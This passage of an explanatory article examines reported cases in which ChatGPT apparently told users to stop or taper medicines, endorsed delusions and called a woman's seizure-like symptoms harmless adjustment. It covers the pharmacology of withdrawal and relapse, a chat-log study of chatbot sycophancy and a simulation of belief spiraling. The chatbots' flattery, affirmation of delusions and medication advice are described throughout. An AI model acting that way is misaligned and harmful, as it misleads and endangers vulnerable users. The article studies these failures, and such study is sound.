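Evidence of intent would have to be about people, such as records of what OpenAI's staff knew and what they rewarded in training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who has long warned about AI, suggested to the newspaper that OpenAI might have primed ChatGPT to entertain delusions by optimising it to keep users talking. ChatGPT's account of itself is not evidence for or against this claim about how the company trained it.

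Torres believed the confession, as he had believed everything else the chatbot told him. When the article appeared in June, he thought that he was corresponding with a sentient AI and that his mission was to stop OpenAI from removing its morality. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* is only half right that his delusion lifted, because he resumed trusting the chatbot after he stopped believing its story about the simulation. The article doesn't report whether he started taking his pills again or how he felt without them, so his case is good evidence of what a chatbot may advise but poor evidence of the physical effects of following that advice.

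### What two relatives reported

The woman with schizophrenia had managed her illness with medication for years before she became hooked on ChatGPT, according to Al-Sibai. Her false premise, that her diagnosis was wrong, was more modest than Torres's but had the same effect on her medication use. Someone who becomes convinced that she doesn't have schizophrenia may see no reason to keep taking a drug for it, so she could decide to stop without ChatGPT ever suggesting it. The woman's sister, who told the magazine about her, said that she also used ChatGPT to confirm the harm her drugs were doing, including side effects she didn't have.

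If the sister is right, a rule against telling users to stop their medicines would not have been enough, because the harm came from ChatGPT agreeing that the woman's diagnosis was wrong. But the sister's account is the only one. She is unnamed, and the magazine prints no messages from the chats. She also mentions an earlier psychotic episode, in which the woman threw her phone into Puget Sound because she thought it was spying on her. People who are becoming psychotic often stop believing that they are ill, so the woman may have doubted her diagnosis before ChatGPT agreed with her. In that case, ChatGPT's agreement would still be a serious failure, but it would not have started the relapse.

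Al-Sibai adds that the magazine heard of other people who went off drugs for schizophrenia or bipolar disorder because a chatbot told them to. She gives no names, dates or messages, so these stories add little evidence. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, called this outcome the "greatest danger" he could imagine the technology posing to a person with mental illness. He was judging how bad it would be, not how often it happens.

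The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission is more direct about the medicine. Gizmodo, which obtained it through a freedom-of-information request, quotes its claim that ChatGPT was "advising him not to take his prescribed medication". In other respects it is weaker evidence than the sister's account. The agency blacked out parts of the complaints to protect privacy, which Gizmodo says made them impossible to verify. Anyone can file such a complaint, and no reporter questioned this mother, whereas Al-Sibai's magazine could question the sister.

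The mother had less to gain from exaggerating than a plaintiff has, because a complaint to the agency doesn't bring damages. But she may not have read the chat herself. If her son told her that ChatGPT was against his medication, he could have sincerely mistaken a mention of side effects for advice to stop.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues examined chat logs containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, whereas press stories about chatbot delusions usually include only a few selected, striking messages. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they invited people to upload their chats through a survey. They received more logs from the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred some participants. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o in 81 per cent of cases. They left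 out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study can describe such conversations but not estimate how many users have them.

Members of the team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 labels for things that users and chatbots did, which they later cut to 28. A Gemini model from Google then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each label fitted. The researchers counted a label as present at a score of 7, or 9 for some labels. To check the results, they had three people judge each of 560 messages and compared the majority view with the model's. The two agreed 78 per cent of the time. Because they would have agreed on about 49 per cent by chance, the researchers used a measure called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

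κ = (0.78 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.57

That is moderate, and close to the 0.61 that the human raters reached among themselves on a related measure.

The study's best-known finding is that sycophancy was pervasive in the conversations. It puts the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy at more than 80 per cent in one place and more than 70 per cent in another, citing the same chart both times. The table lists the main labels behind the figure and the result of checking 20 messages for each label.

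| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Model found it in | Most human raters found it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Gave the user or his ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 13 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Restated what the user had written | 36.3% | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claimed that others admired the user | 3.6% | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

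The figure for praise is fairly reliable. The model labelled far too many messages as claiming grand significance, so the true share is probably well below 37.5 per cent. The last label would cover what ChatGPT told Torres about the vanished message, but the check found no example that most raters accepted, so the reliability of that figure is unknown.

The labels also cover more than sycophancy in the usual sense, since they include praise for a good idea and plain summaries of what the user wrote. There is no comparison group of ordinary users, so part of the 70 or 80 per cent may reflect how chatbots talk to everyone.

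The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 29 per cent of their messages, while the users did so in 15.5 per cent of theirs. The model and the human raters applied these two labels at similar rates. The gap doesn't establish that the chatbots started the delusions, because they tend to write longer messages, which have more room for a delusional statement. But it does suggest that they did more than repeat what users told them. Torres's conversation fits this pattern, since ChatGPT added the mythology to his vague sense that something was wrong.

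None of the 28 labels concerns medicines. One participant discussed the hallucinogenic drug DMT and misdiagnoses of mental illness with a chatbot, and later tried to found a church, but the summary of his log doesn't include the chatbot's advice on either topic. The closest label, which the model applied 106 times, is for messages that help users harm themselves. It excludes drug abuse unless the message is explicitly about suicide or self-harm.

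One of the definition's examples of what not to count is a message, apparently from one of the logs, in which a chatbot told a user that without a court order he should be legally free to stop taking his medication. Moore and colleagues excluded it because stopping a medicine "is not clearly harmful absent further context". That is reasonable when a message is judged alone, since people may refuse a drug and some have good reason to. But the model that classified the messages was given only three earlier ones, and a user might have mentioned his diagnosis weeks before. Under the same rules, the instruction Torres received would probably have been excluded too.

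## What stopping, cutting or adding a drug does to the body

Moore and colleagues reasonably declined to count every message in favour of stopping a medicine as harmful. The harm depends on the drug, the illness and how far the body has adapted to the treatment. Published accounts include a laboratory finding for three of the six main cases: bromide in the bromide patient, lamotrigine in Wan, and a mixture of alcohol, Xanax and kratom in Nelson. No account includes a blood test for Torres, Rosenthal or the woman with schizophrenia, so readers can only infer the physical effects from what such drugs usually do.

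### The drug leaves first

When someone stops taking a drug, its level in the blood usually falls by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/half-life)

C0 is the starting level and C(t) is the level after time t. Half the drug remains after one half-life, a quarter after two and about 3 per cent after five.

If a drug quietens nerve cells every day for months, the cells can become less sensitive to it or more excitable in other ways. These changes often outlast the drug, and for a while nothing balances them. The resulting symptoms tend to be the opposite of the drug's effects, such as sleeplessness after stopping a sleeping pill.

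Suppose the body's adaptation to the drug exactly cancels the drug's effect on the day of the last dose, then fades with a half-life of seven days. The imbalance on any later day is then the remaining share of the adaptation minus the remaining share of the drug.

| Days after the last dose | Imbalance, drug half-life 1 day | Imbalance, drug half-life 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 11% |
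| 3 | 62% | 24% |
| 7 | 49% | 30% |
| 14 | 25% | 21% |
| 28 | 6% | 6% |

These numbers are invented, and real adaptation may not fade so neatly. But they illustrate why the worst days can come after most of the drug has gone, and why a drug that leaves the body slowly often causes milder symptoms. A taper works similarly, lowering the drug level gradually so that the adaptation has time to fade too.

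### Withdrawal or relapse

Withdrawal is the set of symptoms caused by this imbalance. Relapse is the return of the illness that the drug was controlling, and it can happen even if the body hasn't adapted to the drug. For example, someone who stops taking a drug that suppressed seizures may still be prone to them. Withdrawal usually passes in days or weeks, though it can last for months. The risk of relapse continues for as long as the person needs the drug and isn't taking it. A slower taper can therefore ease withdrawal, but a person who still needs the drug remains at risk of relapse.

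People confuse withdrawal with relapse because the symptoms overlap. Either can cause anxiety after someone stops an anti-anxiety drug, or seizures after someone stops an antiseizure drug. Doctors suspect withdrawal when the patient has symptoms they never had before treatment, or when symptoms began soon after the drug level fell. They may also check whether the symptoms clear within days of restarting the drug, since a relapse often takes longer to treat. None of these signs is conclusive.

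Someone who mistakes withdrawal for relapse may go back to a drug they no longer need. Mistaking a serious illness for withdrawal is often more dangerous, because the person may wait for it to pass by itself. ChatGPT encouraged Wan to make this second mistake. The Indian Express reports that four days into the taper, she became confused while typing and couldn't make sense of what she was reading. The next day she was on the couch with her computer, then found herself in bed with no idea how she had decided to go there. She told ChatGPT that this felt like her past seizures. It called the confusion a sign that her brain was returning to "its own regulatory rhythm", and the lost time a "low-power mode" before sleep.

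These were probably seizures, though nobody was recording her brain activity. Even if they were withdrawal symptoms, they would not have been safe, because withdrawal from an antiseizure drug can cause seizures. NDTV (2026) advises people with epilepsy to contact their doctors promptly if they have confusion or memory lapses during a change of medication, rather than assume they are just adjusting to it.

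### The lamotrigine in Wan's blood

Lamotrigine probably works by holding back sodium channels, which nerve cells need in order to fire. GSK, the maker of the brand Lamictal, acknowledges in its label, the official prescribing information, that the precise mechanism is unknown. IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'* (2026) gives the post-mortem level alleged in the complaint as 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower end of the therapeutic range. That puts the lower end at about 3. The number of half-lives it takes to fall from 3 to 0.64 is:

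log₂(3 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 2.2

The time this takes varies a good deal between people, partly because other medicines change how fast the liver processes lamotrigine. The table uses the label's half-lives for people taking repeated doses.

| Group in the label | Half-life | Time to fall from 3 to 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers on no other drug, average | 25.4 hours | 2.4 days |
| The fastest of these volunteers | 11.6 hours | 1.1 days |
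| The slowest of these volunteers | 61.6 hours | 5.7 days |
| Patients also taking carbamazepine or certain other antiseizure drugs, average | 12.6 hours | 1.2 days |
| Volunteers also taking valproate, average | 70.3 hours | 6.5 days |

These times assume that her level started at 3 and that she took no more of the drug. Her level on the full dose was probably higher. The average level equals the daily dose divided by clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the body clears of the drug each day. At an assumed weight of 55 kilograms, the label's average clearance is about 46 litres a day, so her daily dose of 400 milligrams would give an average level of about 8.7 micrograms per millilitre. On that estimate, her level had fallen by more than 90%.

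According to the complaint, Wan sent her last message at about 8.01 p.m. Seattle time on 11 February, the day after her last dose. If she died a day and a half after that dose, and the drug had its average half-life, her level would have been about 1.7 when she took it. The taper would then have brought her below the therapeutic range before she stopped the drug completely. But someone still taking a small fraction of the full dose every day could also have a level of 0.64.

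A post-mortem level may also differ from the level at death, because the drug can still move from the organs into the blood after the body stops clearing it, and nobody found her for two days. Even in living patients, the therapeutic range is only a rough guide, and according to GSK's label, the value of monitoring lamotrigine levels has not been established.

A low lamotrigine level also does not establish the cause of death. *Determination of lamotrigine in human plasma by HPLC-PDA* describes a laboratory method that its developers tried on 11 post-mortem samples. The lowest level, 0.29, came from a 79-year-old man who had died in an accidental fall. The measurement in Wan's case is good evidence that she had much less lamotrigine in her body than her prescription would have produced, but it is not good evidence that the low level killed her.

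### Whether 25 days was too fast

Under GSK's label, doctors should withdraw lamotrigine over at least two weeks unless a safety problem requires a faster withdrawal. The alleged schedule took about 25 days, so it wasn't too fast by this standard alone.

The label's two-week minimum, however, is a precaution against withdrawal seizures. According to the label, two people in trials for bipolar disorder had seizures shortly after stopping lamotrigine abruptly. They were presumably not taking it for epilepsy, so their seizures look more like withdrawal than relapse. The minimum doesn't show that a patient with active epilepsy can do without the drug, or that two weeks is slow enough for her.

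Wan had none of the months of supervision that her neurologist, Poolos, described, and ChatGPT explained away the signs a doctor would have looked for. The more basic problem was that she stopped at all. Poolos told The New York Times that it would be malpractice to take her off medication "when it's clearly working". If ChatGPT had spread the same plan over a year, she might have had more chances to turn back, but she would still have ended up off a drug that was helping her.

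Restarting the medicine was also more complicated than taking a tablet. Lamotrigine can cause severe skin reactions, and NDTV explains that a patient who has been off it long enough may have to build the dose up again gradually. When Wan asked on her last evening whether to take it again, she needed a doctor to decide that night.

### Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy

The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to SUDEP. *Sudden unexpected infant death, sudden unexplained death in childhood*, a review of several kinds of sudden death, defines SUDEP as a sudden death in someone with epilepsy that injury or drowning doesn't explain. The definition excludes cases with a documented prolonged seizure, and the post-mortem examination must find no poisoning or anatomical cause. The definition doesn't require evidence of any seizure, so the diagnosis can't establish that Wan had one that night.

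Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) affects about 1.2 in every 1,000 people with epilepsy each year. The strongest known risk factor is the tonic-clonic seizure, a convulsion in which the body stiffens and then jerks. *The Role of Loss‐of‐Function KCNH2 Variants in Cardiac Arrhythmias* reports that people who have one or two of these seizures a year face 5 to 22 times the risk of those who have never had one, and that three or more a year raise the risk 15 to 32 times. Hospitals have recorded some cases of SUDEP while monitoring patients. According to *The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis as a neuromodulatory target*, most of these followed a convulsion, and breathing stopped before the heart did.

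*Current perspectives in sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP)* notes that nearly two thirds of people who die of SUDEP die in bed, mostly face down. *Sudden death in epilepsy*, a review of the heart's part in these deaths, cites an odds ratio of 67 for people who had convulsions and didn't share a bedroom. This may be because another person in the room might be able to turn them over or get help, but Wan was apparently alone in her apartment.

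She was also coming off her drug, and her seizures had never entirely stopped. The 2018 editorial *Sudden Death in Epilepsy* ranks the lack of any antiseizure drug in a person who has had a seizure within the past year third among the known risk factors. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether she had convulsions. The silence on the phone, the lost time and the "otherworldly" feeling she described to ChatGPT sound more like seizures confined to part of the brain. Such seizures can spread and become convulsions, and this is more likely when a person has less protection from a drug.

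US regulators have warned that lamotrigine could disturb the heartbeat of people with certain heart diseases. *Risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) with lamotrigine* (Nightscales, Barnard and colleagues, 2023) compared 101 people who had died of SUDEP, or in a few cases nearly died, with 199 living patients. However, those who had been taking lamotrigine when they were admitted for monitoring were at no greater risk of SUDEP afterwards. Recent convulsions more than doubled the risk, whatever drug the patient took. Of 14 people who had been prescribed lamotrigine and had a post-mortem test, eight had levels below the therapeutic range and six had levels within it, so a full dose would not have guaranteed Wan's survival.

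The timing makes it less likely that she would have died then anyway. GSK's label cites a SUDEP rate of about 5 per 1,000 patients a year in epilepsy that resists treatment. At that rate, the chance of dying this way in any particular 25 days is about 1 in 3,000. This suggests that the taper contributed, but the calculation overstates the evidence, because reporters learned of her only after she died. Many people with epilepsy presumably consult chatbots, and some of them will die in any given month for unrelated reasons.

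If a taper multiplies the risk of death by k, then (k − 1) ÷ k of the deaths during such tapers would not otherwise have happened. That is half of them if the risk doubles and four fifths if it rises fivefold. The taper probably contributed in Wan's case, but nobody has measured k for a patient like Wan, so no one can reliably say how much.

### Sleeping pills and anti-anxiety drugs

The New York Times doesn't name the sleeping pills or the anti-anxiety drug that Torres gave up. Many such drugs are benzodiazepines, the family that includes Xanax, or act at the same place in the brain. They strengthen the effect of GABA, an inhibitory messenger, as bromide also does. When someone whose brain has adapted to one of these drugs stops taking it, the brain has too little inhibition for a time.

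Trouble sleeping is a common result of stopping benzodiazepines. Kales, Scharf and Kales reported in *Rebound Insomnia* (1978) that people who stopped certain benzodiazepines could sleep worse than they had before taking any. Stopping can also cause anxiety, trembling and sensitivity to noise. In severe withdrawal, a person can become delirious or have seizures, even with no history of epilepsy. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered a stronger warning for all benzodiazepines, which covers life-threatening reactions to stopping suddenly or cutting the dose too fast.

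The danger of stopping a drug depends heavily on how much someone has taken and for how long. Stopping may have done little if Torres took a sleeping pill only on bad nights, but stopping abruptly would have been dangerous if he had taken benzodiazepines daily for months. His anti-anxiety drug may also have been something other than a benzodiazepine, such as an antidepressant. It is reasonable to infer that he slept poorly after stopping, but he would probably have slept badly anyway because he was talking to the chatbot for up to 16 hours a day. No published account mentions a seizure.

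### Antipsychotics and mood stabilisers

The evidence on antipsychotics is better because researchers have often replaced the drug with a placebo in trials. Leucht, Tardy and colleagues (2012) combined 65 such trials in *Antipsychotic drugs versus placebo for relapse prevention in schizophrenia*. Within about a year, 64 per cent of people on placebo had relapsed, compared with 27 per cent of those who stayed on an antipsychotic. Doctors could have mistaken some withdrawal symptoms for relapse, especially where a trial stopped the drug abruptly. But the drugs had a similar advantage in trials that withdrew them gradually, so withdrawal probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

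The results also show that some people stay well without the drug for a year, while others relapse on it. Antipsychotics can cause weight gain, sluggishness and movement disorders, so wanting to take less is not in itself a symptom of illness. Moncrieff, Crellin and colleagues (2023) tested dose reduction in the RADAR trial, with 253 people in England who had schizophrenia or another recurrent psychotic disorder. Half stayed on their usual treatment. The others reduced their dose gradually under a psychiatrist, who could slow the reduction or raise the dose again.

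After two years the groups did about equally well in their social lives and daily functioning, which was the trial's main question, but 25 per cent of the reduction group had relapsed badly enough to go into hospital, compared with 13 per cent of the other group. The trial had excluded people whose clinicians thought a reduction would be seriously risky. The risk of hospital admission roughly doubled even under these conditions, so it is probably at least as high for someone who stops alone because a chatbot told her she isn't ill.

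The woman with schizophrenia fits this pattern. She had managed for years on medication and became strange and aggressive after stopping. Relapse is the most likely explanation, but that is inferred from her sister's account. Nobody has published the drug's name, the date she stopped or a psychiatrist's assessment.

Stopping a mood stabiliser may provoke the illness as well as leave it untreated. In *Risk of recurrence following discontinuation of lithium treatment in bipolar disorder*, Suppes, Baldessarini and colleagues (1991) pooled 14 studies of people with bipolar disorder. More than half of the new episodes came within ten weeks of stopping lithium, although patients had taken it for an average of two and a half years. The episodes should have been more spread out if the illness were simply resuming its natural course, so the clustering suggests a rebound distinct from both pure withdrawal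 and ordinary relapse.

Rosenthal is unlikely to have had such a rebound. CBS News reports that his doctor had only recently prescribed the mood stabiliser, so his brain had had little time to adapt to it. If he never took any, no drug level fell, and the possible harm was that an illness went untreated. The report doesn't name the mood stabiliser. It says he was taking Adderall, an amphetamine stimulant, and stimulants can bring on or worsen mania in some people. He was seriously unwell and spent weeks in hospital, but the published facts don't show how much the missing drug, the stimulant and the course of his illness each contributed.

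### Antidepressants

Stopping an antidepressant can cause dizziness, nausea, irritability and sensations like small electric shocks. Depression doesn't normally cause these shocks, so they help doctors tell withdrawal from a return of the illness. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, found that about 31 per cent of people had at least one symptom after stopping an antidepressant. So did about 17 per cent of people who stopped a placebo, which means expectation and everyday complaints account for part of the 31 per cent. About 3 per cent of people had severe symptoms after stopping an antidepressant.

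Relapse is a separate risk. In *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (2021), Lewis, Marston and colleagues followed 478 patients of British family doctors for a year. All of them felt well enough to consider stopping their antidepressants. Of those who switched gradually to a placebo, 56 per cent relapsed, compared with 39 per cent of those who stayed on their drug. Since 44 per cent of those who stopped did not relapse, a doctor could reasonably support either choice for such a patient. It is much harder to say the same about Wan's lamotrigine.

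Wan's first experiment, in 2025, was with an antidepressant. She began cutting the tablets just after she was prescribed them, so her body had hardly adapted to the drug and withdrawal was unlikely. She probably took too little for it to help, as Poolos had warned. No account reports a measured level of the drug or whether her mood changed.

### More ketamine

Torres also increased his ketamine use. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors, docking sites for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger. One widely held explanation of its effects is that small amounts mainly block the receptors on inhibitory cells, so other cells become more active and communicate in a disorderly way. People who take it may feel detached from their bodies or find their surroundings unreal, an effect called dissociation.

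In controlled studies, drugs have produced symptoms resembling psychosis in healthy people. For *Subanesthetic Effects of the Noncompetitive NMDA Antagonist, Ketamine, in Humans* (1994), Krystal, Karper and colleagues gave 19 volunteers ketamine and a placebo on separate days, and neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which was which. Ketamine made some volunteers suspicious or disorganised in their thinking, distorted their perceptions and impaired their memory. The symptoms were short-lived, and the volunteers knew they might have received a drug, so the study can't show that ketamine alone creates a lasting delusion.

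Ketamine's half-life is a few hours, so a single dose would have almost disappeared by the next day. Something else would have to sustain a belief for a week or more, such as repeated doses or a chatbot that kept explaining the experience. Torres said he had followed ChatGPT's instruction to take more ketamine, but nobody has published how much he took, how often, or any blood level. Taking more could well have made the world seem less real to him.

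### Several sedatives at once

A sleeping person keeps breathing because cells in the brainstem respond to carbon dioxide in the blood. If breathing becomes too shallow, carbon dioxide builds up, and the brainstem makes the person breathe harder or wakes them. Opioids weaken this response. Alcohol and benzodiazepines make it harder to wake, and they can relax the throat until it partly closes. Someone who has taken several of these drugs may lose both the drive to breathe and the ability to wake. Nausea is also dangerous, because a deeply sedated person may vomit and inhale the vomit.

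For this reason, surviving each substance separately is no evidence that the combination is safe. In *Benzodiazepine prescribing patterns and deaths from drug overdose*, Park, Saitz and colleagues (2015) followed US veterans who had received opioid painkillers. Those who also had a current benzodiazepine prescription died of overdoses at nearly four times the rate of those who had never had one. The veterans prescribed both may have been sicker to begin with, so the combination may not explain the whole difference.

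Kratom is less well understood than prescription opioids. Its main active ingredient acts on the same receptors but activates them only partly, and kratom products vary in strength. Olsen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found 152 overdose deaths in which laboratories had detected kratom. In all but seven, the laboratories also detected other substances, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the tests had missed others in those seven.

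IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* (2026) gives the cause of Nelson's death as asphyxiation, consistent with the toxicology report's conclusion that the mixture probably stopped his breathing. The laboratory identified the substances, but nobody saw him die, so the sequence of events is inferred from the drugs' usual effects. His parents also allege that ChatGPT recommended adding Benadryl, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness, though it isn't among the substances that Gizmodo lists from the toxicology report. Press accounts don't give the concentrations of alcohol, kratom or Xanax, so outsiders can't tell whether he would have survived the first two without the Xanax.

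## How the altered state affects the next conversation

Someone who changes a drug on a chatbot's advice may go back to the same chatbot when they start to feel odd, which can create a feedback loop. The change can impair their judgement or cause strange experiences. If they describe these experiences to the chatbot and it explains them as progress, they may carry on with the change that caused them.

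Of the six main cases, only Wan's has published messages that cover most of this loop. When she reported confusion and lost time, ChatGPT told her that both were signs of her brain adjusting. It also told her she was "absolutely not to worry", according to Mint. Occasionally it told her to trust her doctors instead, according to Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

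The taper may not have caused all of her symptoms, since she had a few seizures a month even on the full dose. A caption in The Straits Times also mentions conversations in 2025 that stretched late into the night, and lost sleep can trigger seizures in people with epilepsy. If she was still staying up late in January, the chatbot use could have contributed to her symptoms even without the drug advice.

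It is less clear that the symptoms made her easier to persuade. She recognised the lost time as seizure-like, and she was still raising worries on her last evening. Her mother told the Times, as Mint quotes her, "It's like she was under a spell." That could equally describe clouded judgement or trust built up over three years. ChatGPT's explanation might have persuaded someone who was thinking clearly, because it made the symptoms that should have stopped the taper seem harmless.

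Her confusion may also have mattered because people often can't remember a seizure and depend on somebody who saw it. Wan was apparently alone, so the only other account of her missing time came from ChatGPT, which had only her own description to draw on.

### Sleep loss, ketamine and suggestibility

*Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), by Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, reports the best known experiment on sleep and persuasion. The researchers had 88 people do computer tasks and warned them that pressing the Escape key could destroy the study's data. Half later spent a night awake in the laboratory and half slept. In the morning, the researchers asked everyone to sign a statement falsely saying that they had pressed the key. On the first request, 50 per cent of those who had stayed awake signed, compared with 18 per cent of those who had slept.

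Some of the tired participants may have signed without believing what they signed, just so they could go home. But someone can also follow a drug schedule without fully believing in it. A chatbot can repeat its advice many times in one night, and in the experiment more people in both groups signed when the researchers asked again.

Sleep loss can also produce mild versions of psychotic symptoms. In *Disrupting Sleep* (2018), Reeve, Emsley and colleagues limited 68 people to four hours of sleep a night for three nights. They reported more paranoia, hallucination-like experiences and disorganised thinking than after three nights of their usual sleep. Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017) tested online sleep therapy in a trial of 3,755 students with insomnia. The therapy improved sleep and slightly reduced paranoia and hallucinations, which makes it more likely that poor sleep contributes to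 such experiences as well as resulting from them.

Reeve and colleagues found no clear increase in grandiosity after three nights of short sleep, though grandiose ideas are common in chatbot delusions. The sleep loss may have been too mild to produce them. Alternatively, sleep loss may make people suspicious and muddled, while the grandiose ideas come from the chatbot.

In *Confidence and psychosis* (2016), Vinckier, Gaillard and colleagues gave healthy volunteers ketamine and a placebo on separate occasions, without telling them or the staff which was which. The volunteers learned by trial and error which choices were rewarded, under rules that changed from time to time. On placebo, they adjusted how they learned as they became more confident that they had found the rule. Ketamine disrupted this adjustment, so they stayed doubtful about a pattern they had good evidence for. A person in this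 state might accept a new explanation more readily, but might also let go of it sooner.

*Evaluation of Early Ketamine Effects on Belief-Updating Biases* (2022), by Bottemanne, Morlaas and colleagues, describes a test closer to the situation of someone seeking reassurance. Patients with treatment-resistant depression estimated their chances of various misfortunes, learned the true averages and then estimated again. Hours after their first ketamine infusion, they changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad. A chatbot that calls a symptom harmless is giving good news. The study had no placebo and the patients knew they were receiving ketamine, so hope may explain part of the result. Healthy people who have taken no drug also tend to favour good news.

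Other drugs have made people more suggestible in small trials. In *LSD enhances suggestibility in healthy volunteers* (2015), Carhart-Harris, Kaelen and colleagues found that ten volunteers responded more strongly to suggested scenes and sensations on LSD than on a placebo. Whalley and Brooks (2009) found a modest effect of the same kind with nitrous oxide, which blocks the same receptors as ketamine. Responding vividly to an imagined scene is very different from believing that one lives in a simulation. *Cannabis increases susceptibility to false memory* (2020) measured something closer to belief. Kloft, Otgaar and colleagues gave 64 volunteers cannabis or a placebo, showed them events in virtual reality, and then gave them misleading information. Those on cannabis accepted more false details as memories, though mostly while the drug was still acting.

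None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and no published trial appears to have tested chatbots on people who were short of sleep, intoxicated or in withdrawal. So the evidence is indirect even for Torres, who took ketamine. It is weaker for Wan, because the experiments didn't induce anything like lamotrigine withdrawal or confusion after a seizure. Feeling ill can also make a person more cautious, as Wan's repeated questions suggest.

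### Two patients who had slept little

Doctors have described two patients in whom drugs or lost sleep coincided with heavy chatbot use. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who took an antidepressant and a prescribed stimulant and had never had psychosis or mania. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o to learn whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find.

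She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It then told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could communicate with him. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic treatment, and she went home after seven days.

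Her psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, now running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, the delusions about her brother returned after she had slept little during air travel. She spent three more days in hospital.

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes Mr A, 41, who had previously had psychosis brought on by cannabis and anabolic steroids. He was writing about what he called AI "quantum research", and his father said he was hardly sleeping because he worked ever longer hours with AI. He called the police from a hotel, afraid that unseen forces were targeting him over this work. Tests confirmed cannabis use and suggested steroid use. He declined admission and left the next day.

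Caldwell and Ho suggest that he may have been in a feedback loop, in which working with AI made him lose sleep and the resulting symptoms made him feel he had to work more. They don't name the AI product or quote any messages, and there was no follow-up, so the evidence for the loop is largely his father's description of his hours. The doctors didn't report in either case that a chatbot had advised a change of medication. The cases support only the later part of the loop, in which a person in an altered state talks to a chatbot and gets worse.

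### Why the order of causes is hard to establish

Lost sleep can bring on mania or psychosis, but it is also an early symptom of both. A chat log of increasingly strange messages over one long night would look much the same whether the chatbot had kept the user awake until he fell ill or he was awake because he was already ill.

Ms A's case is more informative than Mr A's on this point because she missed her first night of sleep while on call and opened ChatGPT only afterwards. She also seems to have used ChatGPT heavily for much of the three months between her two episodes without having delusions, which returned after her sleep was disturbed again. This suggests that disturbed sleep was a trigger. But she was taking a stimulant before both episodes and was no longer on an antipsychotic before the second. The chatbot also gave her a reason to stay awake for the second night of the first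 episode, so one case isn't enough to separate these causes.

Message times, sleep records from a watch or phone, and a count of the tablets left in the bottle would help establish the order of events. If strange ideas usually appeared before the sleep loss or the missed doses, the illness probably came first. In Wan's log, ChatGPT approved the reduction before she reported the confusion, so an altered state caused by the taper can't explain why she started it.

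### An ideal reasoner with a flattering chatbot

A loop can form even when the user's judgement is sound. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who always revises her beliefs by the rules of probability. In each round she voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to how strongly she holds it. The chatbot then looks at two relevant facts and mentions one. She assumes it picks at random, as an impartial chatbot would, but a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.

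Suppose that she is wondering whether her confusion is a warning or a sign of recovery, and that it is really a warning. In the simulation, each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing the other way. A reply therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 in whichever direction it points:

odds that she is recovering = starting odds × 1.5^(replies for recovery − replies against)

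If she starts undecided, one reply for recovery raises her belief in it to 60 per cent. Four more replies for recovery than against it raise her belief to 84 per cent, and twelve more raise it to 99 per cent, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral. How easily such a lead builds up depends on the kind of chatbot.

| Chatbot | Chance that its reply supports recovery, once she has suggested it |
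|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% |
| Sycophantic, but mentions only true facts | 64% |
| Sycophantic in half its replies, and free to invent | 70% |
| Always sycophantic, and free to invent | 100% |

The 64 per cent is the chance that at least one of the two facts favours recovery, or 1 − 0.6 × 0.6. As she becomes more certain, she also states the mistaken opinion more often, which gives the chatbot more opportunities to support it.

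Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Users very rarely became certain of the false belief with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. A chatbot that invented facts at random caused fewer spirals into false belief than one that invented them to please users, so the sycophancy did harm beyond that of the invented facts.

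Limiting the chatbot to facts and warning the user that it might be sycophantic each reduced the spirals but did not eliminate them. A warned user soon recognized the sycophancy of a chatbot that nearly always agreed with her, but a moderately sycophantic one could still mislead her. She also found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot chose which facts to present than when it made things up. This fits the case of Ms A, whose professional experience with language models did not protect her.

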